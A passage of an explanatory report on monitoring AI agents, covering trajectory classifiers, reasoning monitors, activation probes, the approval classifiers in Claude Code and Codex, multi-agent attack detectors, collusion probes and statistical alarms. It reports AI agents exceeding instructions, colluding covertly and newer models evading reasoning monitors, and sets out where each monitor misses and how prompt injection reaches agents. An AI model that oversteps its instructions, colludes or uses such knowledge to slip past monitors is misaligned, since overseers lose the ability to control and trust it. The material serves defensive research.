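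Unfamiliar tasks also reduced the model's ability to locate errors more than they reduced its macro-F1. A version trained without any tasks in simulated physical surroundings had a macro-F1 of 83.09 on those tasks, against 83.84 for a version trained with them, but it located only 38.25 per cent of errors instead of 52.54 per cent. More training data helped up to a point, but training on 50,000 samples gave better results (a macro-F1 of 85.31, with 61.02 per cent of errors located) than training on the full set.

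Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors "regardless of model scale". The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether this holds for the far larger models that companies now use as judges. The same procedure produced the errors for training and testing, and half of the test runs were faulty, whereas real mistakes will be rarer and less clear-cut. TrajAD might flag the insulin run as a reasoning error, but only if its training data contained enough cases of agents treating a pending result as final.

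### A profile of normal behaviour

An operator without any labelled failures can collect normal runs and treat departures from them as suspicious. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) built a profile of normal runs using only tool calls, recording which tools an agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and results. This data came from a gateway that all calls pass through, so the method did not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

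TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. If the agent always looks up symptoms before it recommends a department, the lookup goes on a higher level. If it contacts orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, the two share a level. This lets the software cut long runs into short, stable units, such as "look up symptoms, recommend orthopaedics". A language model writes down the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, which for this one might be knee or arm pain. When a new run arrives, the software checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. A run that fails either check counts as abnormal.

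The researchers built two agents for the test, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs followed a sequence that never occurs in normal work, because the user had asked for something outside the agent's purpose or a tool had returned malicious instructions. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The baselines were five language models that judged the runs without a profile. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

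| Model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, with profile | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The profile helped every model, but sometimes it also increased false alerts. For DeepSeek-V3 on purchasing, recall rose from 0.757 to 0.933, but the published precision and accuracy imply that false alerts rose from about 12 to about 21 in 300 normal runs. Cutting runs into units was the most important part of the design. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.756, below its score with no profile.

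Liu and colleagues did not measure how well TraceAegis locates errors. They tested it at a technology company, where internal testers attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in software. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated sequence, or 94.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for that trial, which an operator would want to know before installing TraceAegis.

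At the clinic, a profile would flag the insulin run if the agent normally waits for a confirmation before it cancels anything. It could do so at step 3, before the second order goes out. But if the agent has been cancelling first for months and has always been lucky, the profile will include that habit as normal behaviour and the run won't be flagged. A profile also raises false alerts whenever the work changes, for example when the clinic takes on a fifth supplier.

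### A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is usually another language model that receives this text, often together with the tool calls, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. It takes about as much compute as any other model call over a long text, and it adds information about the agent's plans. If the pharmacy agent writes at step 4, "Stock isn't confirmed, but they usually have it", a monitor can flag the run before the report goes out, but it has nothing to flag if the agent never considers whether stock is confirmed.

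Written reasoning also helps investigators. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, led an outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning.

The method depends on models writing down the things that matter, and this has become less certain. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a result from March 2026. Researchers gave models rules for their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's newest model, complied in only 0.3 per cent of long reasoning texts. This was reassuring because a model with so little control over its reasoning would struggle to disguise it.

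In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack, which quotes the document published with the model. OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves, as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, so a model can misbehave less often even as its misbehavior becomes harder to detect.

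A model's reasoning can become less informative even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without detailed notes. The study attributes this to greater ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length sometimes matches a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. The study also found that some models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so control alone does not prove deception.

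A looped Transformer passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking this technique further, until reasoning steps became completely opaque.

Training can also damage monitoring, as Reid and colleagues warned. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and its investigation concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found this mostly convincing, and reported that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the accident had caused the reviewer.

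The trend continued in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though he says monitors that read both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. An alert from a reasoning monitor is still worth acting on, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of safety than it was in the spring.

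### A probe on the model's activations

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to what the text is about or what the model is about to do. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one, a developer collects examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest reports, runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. The developer then fits a weight for each number, so that the score

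*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

comes out near 1 for dishonest examples and near 0 for honest ones. Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. During a run, the software computes *p* at each step and raises an alert when it gets too high.

A probe needs far less computation than the model itself, so it can check every step. It also doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the clinic lacks if it rents a model over the internet. Each new model also needs a new probe. If all the dishonest examples are about money, the probe may learn to detect talk of money. The probe would probably miss the insulin run, because the agent has overlooked something rather than lied.

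OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. This is a research direction, and an operator would need error rates for its own model and tasks before relying on an activation monitor.

The table sets the six types side by side. The last column assumes that each classifier works as intended.

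| Type | Input | Output | Built from | Cost of a check | Flags the insulin run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One call, or a count of calls | Allow or block | Written limits | Almost nothing | No, unless somebody foresaw it |
| Language model as judge | Policy, request, action or trace | Verdict and reason | A prompt | A model call | Probably, if it receives the results |
| Fine-tuned model | Trace | Verdict and step | Thousands of labelled traces | A call to a small model | Perhaps, if it trained on similar errors |
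| Profile | Tool calls and results | Verdict | Normal traces | A lookup, often a model call | Yes, if the agent normally waits for confirmation |
| Reasoning monitor | Written reasoning, often with actions | Verdict or score | A prompt | A model call over long text | Only if the agent mentions the gap |
| Probe | Activations | Score | Labelled examples run through the model | Almost nothing | Probably not |

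### Before the action or after it

Any of these classifiers can run before an action takes effect or after it is over. A check before step 3 could keep Friday's order in place, but it would lack the most informative fact, the cheaper supplier's answer, which arrives only at step 4. A check after step 5 could use the full record, but by then the usual supplier might not accept the order again. Checks made beforehand also delay the agent, so they have to be quick, and each false alert interrupts someone's work.

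*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests ways of approving coding agents' commands in an environment that can undo them. If the approver blocks a command, the software restores the previous state and tells the agent why the command was blocked. The paper also includes a system that blocks nothing, but gives the agent a summary of changes after every command and tools to reverse them. Reversing changes works for files on a computer, but it would not recover insulin that a supplier has already sold to somebody else.

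Programmers commonly review work after it is finished, and a change usually needs approval before it goes live. OpenAI trained a model to review finished code and uses it to check every proposed change in the company. It accepted slightly lower recall for fewer false alerts, reasoning that people stop using a noisy reviewer. That trade-off is reasonable when other checks follow, but a poor choice for the last check before an irreversible action.

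### Claude Code's auto mode

Two products used by many programmers combine these types to judge an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before most commands, and users approved nearly all of them. Its auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, has a classifier decide instead.

Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the current project. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of other agents, goes to a language model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's own comments, which could lead the model to a bad decision, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the model did worse on overeager actions when it received this extra text. Without it, however,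 the model often can't determine where something came from, such as whether a job number belongs to the user or the agent made it up. On the insulin run, it would not receive the words "stock to be confirmed".

The policy has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing other people's review. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete the copies on the shared server. The classifier blocks this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

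The model decides in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. If the second stage used 20 times as much compute as the filter, checking a harmless action would take on average 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 times the filter's compute, compared with 20 times if every action went straight to the second stage.

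The saving comes with more misses, because the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore correct the filter's false alerts but not its misses. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the filter missed 6.6 per cent and the whole system missed 17 per cent, so the second stage cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that reached it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

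### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs no approval to act within those limits, but auto-review passes any request to go beyond them to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible comments, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action. It doesn't receive hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts. This input would give it a better chance than auto mode of noticing the unconfirmed stock, but also makes it more exposed to misleading text.

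The reviewer blocks actions that would send secrets to untrusted places, search for passwords, do lasting damage to security, or cause destruction that is hard to reverse. After a refusal, the agent must find a safer way or ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how review works with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. The agent finds another way after four of the seven refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. On real requests, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent. The other 0.9 per cent is not a false-positive rate, because the comparison was with requests that users had approved, and some of those approvals may have been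 careless.

### How often they are wrong

Anthropic's own figures come from ordinary work and from tests it designed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues created a harder test of 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and compared auto mode's decisions with the correct ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of these commands, and the testers blocked 13.6 per cent.

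| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, employees' work | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, commands from the testers' study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, only actions it judged | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
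| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | – | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review, synthetic planted instructions | – | 0.7% | – |

The miss rates for one product run from 5.7 to 81 per cent, mostly because the tests differ. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Part of the gap arises because the fixed rules kept edits inside the project from reaching the classifier, and these made up 36.8 per cent of the actions. The 17 per cent is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. An operator whose staff give agents vague instructions should expect a miss rate closer to that found by Ji and colleagues than to 5.7 per cent.

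Since the earliest of these tests, Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier more information about the surroundings, such as whether a destination is public, and has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve. After changes prompted by attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. This is weak evidence about the classifiers, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the result.

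Neither product is meant to catch everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model might make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend using reasoning monitors alongside it. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode can catch a bad action whose reasoning looks innocent, while a reasoning monitor can catch bad intentions behind an innocent action.

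Delegation creates a further problem for a classifier that relies on the user's words. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came in the user's own message. When one agent hands a task to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the task is delegated, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the handoff. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's full history before the results go back, in case something that agent read misled it. The second check can only attach a warning, and each check covers only one agent's work.

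## Detecting trouble in the group as a whole

A group detector combines records from several agents and scores their interactions, so it may catch problems that checks on single agents miss, such as the clinic's shrinking account.

### Points, links and paths

An interaction graph is a network with agents as points and their messages or shared resources as links. To build one, software reads the log in chronological order. It adds a point for each new agent and a link whenever one agent sends another a message, and it stores the time, direction and content with the link. Many designs also give tools and accounts their own points. The clinic needs a point for the account because its five purchasing agents rarely write to one another and would otherwise appear unconnected. The account becomes a sixth point with five links running into it, and the amounts on those links total 29,000 dollars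 by noon on Wednesday.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, build the graph twice. The first version comes from the system's configuration and contains every permitted connection. The second grows during the run and contains only what happened. Their software then scores three parts of the graph:

| Part | What the detector checks | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Whether an agent or tool keeps to its role | The finance agent starts ordering medicines |
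| Link | Whether a message carries planted instructions or changes a task without authority | A supplier's message tells the pharmacy agent to raise its order |
| Path | Whether a chain of steps matches a known risky pattern, even if each step looks acceptable | A refused request for prices, a message to the finance agent, then the same prices coming back |

SentinelAgent checks points and links with existing safety models that detect manipulated prompts, invented tool calls and messages that stray from the task. It checks paths against a library of risky patterns. When part of a run matches a pattern, the software rechecks every point and link on that path with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it sends the path to a security analyst. A language model drafts the library from the agents' roles and permissions, and human experts correct it. The researchers considered treating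 every unforeseen path as an attack, but expected too many false alerts.

The researchers tested SentinelAgent on two groups of agents. The first was an email assistant, in which one agent classifies incoming mail, another summarises it and a third writes replies. In one attack, instructions in an email led the assistant to forward a malicious link. In another, an email got the assistant to reveal details of the user's calendar. Both emails followed the same route as ordinary low-priority mail, so the order of the steps could not reveal the attacks. SentinelAgent had to rely on the content of the messages and on tool inputs, such as an unfamiliar recipient. The second group was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft, where a planted file led the agents to run harmful code. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the original request to the code.

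He and colleagues demonstrated SentinelAgent on attacks they had prepared and reported no recall or false-positive rate. They also acknowledge that writing good policies takes expert knowledge, that the language model inside SentinelAgent can be wrong or misled, and that maintaining the graph of a large, long-running system may take a lot of computation.

### Learning the pattern from data

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on examples instead of using a library of paths, which covers only what somebody thought of. The software turns each agent's messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and does the same for the messages on each link. A graph neural network then updates every agent's list by mixing in the lists of the agents that wrote to it. After two updates, an agent's list contains information from agents two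 links away. The software then converts each list into the probability that the agent is under attack. After each round of conversation, it cuts the outgoing links of flagged agents so they can no longer influence the others.

The training data came from groups of GPT-4o-mini agents that included attackers. The tests covered agents told to spread false answers, tools that returned malicious instructions, and false entries in an agent's memory. The table gives the percentage of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously in randomly connected groups.

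| Attack | Model | First answers | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False answers (common-sense questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 28.75 | 54.23 | 29.37 |
| False answers (common-sense questions) | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.75 | 76.25 | 32.18 |
| Malicious tool results | GPT-4o-mini | 3.33 | 26.16 | 3.33 |
| Malicious tool results | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.00 | 17.50 | 24.16 |
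| False memory entries | Llama 3.1 70B | 10.70 | 44.66 | 16.99 |

In most cases G-Safeguard kept the damage close to its starting level, which is high for common-sense questions because the first answers include ordinary mistakes. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did worse with G-Safeguard than without it when tool results were malicious, in all four network layouts tested.

The same detector, trained on groups of eight, worked on larger groups without retraining because it applies one calculation at every point, however many there are. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 50.8 to 11.5 per cent, and in a group of 80 from 22.8 to 2.2 per cent.

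In a test with agents in varied roles, G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80 per cent accuracy. That figure combines misses and false alarms, and false alarms can do harm too. If the software wrongly cut off the clinic's finance agent, the other agents would stop receiving the account balance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard can only limit the spread of an attack, because some agents are already compromised by the time it flags any.

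*LumiMAS* trains without labelled attacks. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress a record into a short code and then try to rebuild the record from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal runs makes larger errors when rebuilding unusual ones, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. One autoencoder receives figures for each agent, such as working time, tokens and tool calls. Another receives embeddings of what the agents' models wrote, and a third combines the codes from the first two. Each processes the whole group's run as a sequence, so it can detect an agent that does ordinary work at the wrong time.

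The researchers collected more than 2,000 normal runs from each of seven applications. They tested on 200 runs per application, half of them faulty, and compared LumiMAS with a language model that judged each agent's input and output. All figures are percentages.

| Fault | LumiMAS combined, recall | LumiMAS combined, false positives | Judge, recall | Judge, false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
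| Invented facts | 64.6 | 11.6 | 21.2 | 6.4 |
| Biased answers | 65.4 | 32.6 | 92.6 | 11.2 |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84.2 | 23.8 | 90.3 | 49.2 |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.2 | 6.0 | 96.6 | 87.2 |
| False entries in a database | 60.8 | 65.4 | 89.0 | 29.6 |

LumiMAS was excellent at detecting web-page attacks, which made agents loop and so changed how long they worked. When the attack used false database entries, it flagged harmless runs more often than faulty ones. The text-only autoencoder did much better on these attacks, with a recall of 71.2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 28.2 per cent, so adding the performance figures made detection worse.

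Averaged over the seven applications, the combined version flagged 26.7 per cent of harmless runs, far too many for people to review. A language model that re-examined the alerts cut the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent. LumiMAS takes about 0.06 seconds per decision, against more than eight seconds for the fastest language-model judge, so it makes sense as a fast first filter. But the researchers chose its alarm threshold using a set of runs in which half were faulty, and an operator who has never had a failure has no faulty runs to use. Replacing an agent's tools also requires retraining the autoencoders.

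SentinelAgent, G-Safeguard and LumiMAS were tested on different faults, so their results can't be used to rank them. MAADBench, a benchmark covered later, compares detection methods directly. None of the tests included a crisis like the clinic's, in which every agent works normally but their combined effect is harmful.

### Collusion that leaves no trace in the messages

Colluding agents have a reason to make their public messages look harmless. Researchers have therefore extended activation probes, which score a model's internal numbers (its activations), from single agents to groups. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) does this on NARCBench, a set of simulated group decisions. The software reads activations from five middle layers of the model at the end of each agent's public message. A linear probe, trained on equal numbers of colluding and honest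 agents, uses them to score each agent, and the software combines these scores into one for the group.

The probe looked almost perfect, with an AUROC near 1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 0.5 is chance. As a check, the researchers trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents. It scored near chance, which they took to confirm that the first probe was not relying on incidental differences.

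That check could not distinguish colluding from being instructed to collude, because every colluder on NARCBench had received that instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused it. They simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In each committee, three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote. A hidden subgroup may try to push through the option that the evidence does not support.

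| Test | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Simple rule that checks the votes, after the vote | 0.990 |
| Published probe recipe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest agents | 1.00 |
| The same probe with the instruction removed from the agents' context | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to join, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Probes on agents with the collusive goal trained into the model | 0.995 |

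The published recipe could not distinguish colluding agents from agents that had refused. AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations drift away from normal ones, did no better in Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, where it flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. The rule that checks votes found nothing before the vote, when an operator could still have intervened, which illustrates the risk of scoring too late.

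The encouraging results are in the last two rows. Activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision, and probes trained only on agents instructed to pursue a goal also picked out agents whose goal came from training. However, AUROC overstates how well a probe would perform as a working monitor. Mohsin and Rahman cite a study in which a probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold while its AUROC barely changed. When they allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of harmless discussions, the probe trained on free choices caught 45 per cent of attempts. The best monitor of public statements they could build caught 5 per cent, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued openly for the target before the vote.

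They also built an alarm that runs during the discussion and works without specifying how many agents are colluding. It uses a scan statistic, which searches for the subgroup whose scores are most unusual when taken together. With eight agents, testing every possible subgroup takes 255 calculations, but with 500 agents there are far too many subgroups to test. Faster versions sort the agents by score and test only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. The alarm caught 93 per cent of attempts in the round when the instruction arrived, at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, mostly by detecting which agents had received the instruction. The false-alarm rate did not hold when the prompts were worded differently, so a clinic would have to reset the threshold after rewriting its agents' instructions.

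All of this requires the activations of every agent in the group, which the clinic could not get for its suppliers' sales agents.

### Small changes in many counts

Some trouble shows up in simple counts. If two agents that normally exchange 2 messages an hour start to exchange 20, the count is a warning whatever the messages contain. A lasting rise from 2 to 4 is harder to detect, because an hour with 4 messages is not unusual even at the old rate. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 hours, a little over a year, a fixed limit would have to be 10 messages an hour. At the new rate of 4, the count would reach that limit only about once in five days.

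The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*))

Here *x* is the number of messages in the latest hour, *a* is the normal hourly rate and *b* is the raised rate that the operator wants to detect. Each hour, the software adds to *S* the logarithm of the count's probability at the raised rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, an hour with 2 messages lowers *S* by 0.61, and an hour with 4 raises it by 0.77. The software raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, a quiet month does not delay the next alarm.

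A standard approximation sets *h* to the natural logarithm of the permitted time between false alarms, here ln(10,000), or about 9.2. After the change, *S* gains an average of *b* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*) per hour, and the delay is *h* divided by this rate.

| Change in messages per hour | Average gain in *S* per hour | Approximate delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| From 2 to 20 | 28.05 | 20 minutes |
| From 2 to 4 | 0.77 | 12 hours |
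| From 2 to 3 | 0.22 | 43 hours |

The approximation assumes that messages arrive independently, that the operator knows the normal rate, and that the new rate is *b*. Agents' messages tend to come in bursts, which produces more false alarms than the formula predicts. The approximation also ignores how far *S* overshoots the threshold. It is least accurate for the big jump, because software that counts by the hour cannot raise an alarm after 20 minutes. If the software counts by the minute and the operator wants the same protection against false alarms, *h* becomes ln(600,000), or 13.3, and the delay is about 28 minutes.

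A change can also be too small to detect in any one agent but obvious in the group's total. Suppose 500 agents each make an average of 2 odd calls a day, such as requests to a tool the agent has never used, and the average rises to 2.3. If the calls follow the usual pattern for rare, independent events, the standard deviation for one agent is the square root of 2, or about 1.4. A rise of 0.3 is about a fifth of that, which is too small to notice. But the group's total rises from 1,000 to 1,150, and its standard deviation is about 32, so the new total is 4.7 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce a total that high on roughly one day in several hundred thousand.

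This depends heavily on the agents being independent. If every two agents' counts have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the total grows by a factor of √(1 + 499*r*). A correlation of only 0.01 reduces the signal from 4.7 to 1.9 standard deviations, and 0.05 reduces it to 0.9. Adding more agents hardly helps, since with a correlation of 0.01 even a million agents would give a signal of only about 2.1.

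Agents that run on the same model and serve the same company are likely to behave in correlated ways. If a supplier changes its website, for example, they may all try unfamiliar tools on the same morning. The operator can remove some of this correlation by counting unusual tool calls per task, or by comparing agents that received an update with agents that did not. Subtracting every common cause would be a mistake, though, because a faulty update that reaches all 500 agents at once may be the start of a crisis.

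Totals are less sensitive than single-agent tests when only a few agents change. If five of the 500 agents go from 2 odd calls a day to 20, the total rises by 90, or 2.8 standard deviations, while each of the five is nearly 13 standard deviations above its own normal level. An operator should therefore test single agents, teams and the whole population, and allow for the extra false alarms from running several tests.

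### How easily a group tips

CUSUM can react only after behaviour has begun to change. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure beforehand how easily a group would change.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of agents on nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. At each step the software picked one agent at random, gave it a list of what all the others supported, and asked for its own choice. For nearly all models and topics, one formula described the probability *P* that the agent picked the first opinion:

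*P* = ½ (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *q*)])

The number *m* describes the state of the group, and is 1 when everyone holds the first opinion, −1 when everyone holds the second, and 0 when the group is evenly split. The constant β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *q* measures how far they lean towards the first opinion regardless of the majority. (The original paper writes *h* for *q*.) Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

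The theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the opinion its members do not prefer if β is greater than 1 and the strength of their preference, *q*, is below √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β). With β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, so a group with a preference of 0.1 could get stuck but one with a preference of 0.4 could not. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. When the researchers started groups on the opinion their members did not prefer, the limit correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the preferred opinion.

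They then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On one contested social question, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, even 225 could not permanently change the opinion of another group of 50. The number needed to tip a group could be predicted from β and *q*, and the predictions agreed well with the experiments. For β = 2 and a preference of 0.1, the equations give about 15 stubborn agents for a group of 50. In some cases, they found that less than 10 per cent was enough.

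These agents had no memory, tools or evidence to weigh, and the software showed each of them everybody's opinion. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a setting closer to real work. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to either escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. The instructions rewarded an agent for matching its partner's choice, so the pressure to conform was part of the design. After 15 ordinary rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

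Testing agents one at a time would have been misleading here. A lone agent dismissed two nearly identical alerts at rates only 4 percentage points apart. In a group without attackers, the difference was 28 points in the opposite direction.

The forecast starts from the ordinary rounds. For each number *d* from 0 to 5, Magistrali and Shani measured *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismissed the alert when *d* of its five remembered partners had done so. If the honest agents dismiss at rate *m* and *k* of the 12 agents always dismiss, the share of dismissals that an agent encounters is

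*f* = ((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*) / 12

For example, *f* is 0.77 when *m* = 0.654 and *k* = 4. The binomial formula uses *f* to give the probability of remembering *d* dismissals, for each *d* from 0 to 5. Weighting *g*(*d*) by these probabilities gives a new dismissal rate, and the forecast is the value of *m* for which this new rate equals *m*. Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks.

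| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The forecasts were very close to the measured rates, but the test was easy to pass. Forecasts had to fall within 0.05 of the measured rate in two of three cases, and guessing 0.65 every time would have done so in all three. On average, the forecasts were still about five times closer than that guess. The researchers had also used earlier attacks of other sizes to help choose the type of model, so the method drew on some information about attacks, although the curve *g*(*d*) was measured only in harmless rounds. Forecasts for groups of up to 48 agents were also within 0.05, but tended to be slightly too high.

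The damage in these groups mostly faded once the attackers were gone. When the researchers replaced six attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate returned to roughly its old level. The groups recovered less fully when the researchers removed the attackers without replacing them. Four of the groups without replacements had reached a state in which at least three-quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. All four left that state but later returned to it.

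In both studies' theories, recovery depends on how much an agent's next choice shifts when the group's behaviour shifts a little, although the studies seem to disagree about recovery itself. Disturbances die out if the agent's response is always smaller than the shift that caused it, but if the response is larger over some range, the group can have two stable states and stay in the wrong one. Magistrali and Shani estimate an upper limit of 0.90 for the ratio of response to shift in their agents, although the uncertainty extends past 1. In the formula from De Marzo and colleagues, the largest value of this ratio is β.

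An operator could use harmless logs to measure how strongly agents influence one another. When the clinic's agents began to mark orders as urgent because other agents did, the managers could have checked how often an agent chose "urgent" after reading notes on zero to five urgent orders. If the share jumped from 10 per cent after two urgent orders to 90 per cent after three, a single agent that favoured "urgent" might lead the rest to choose it too. The managers could then hide agents' choices from one another or watch the count of urgent orders more closely.

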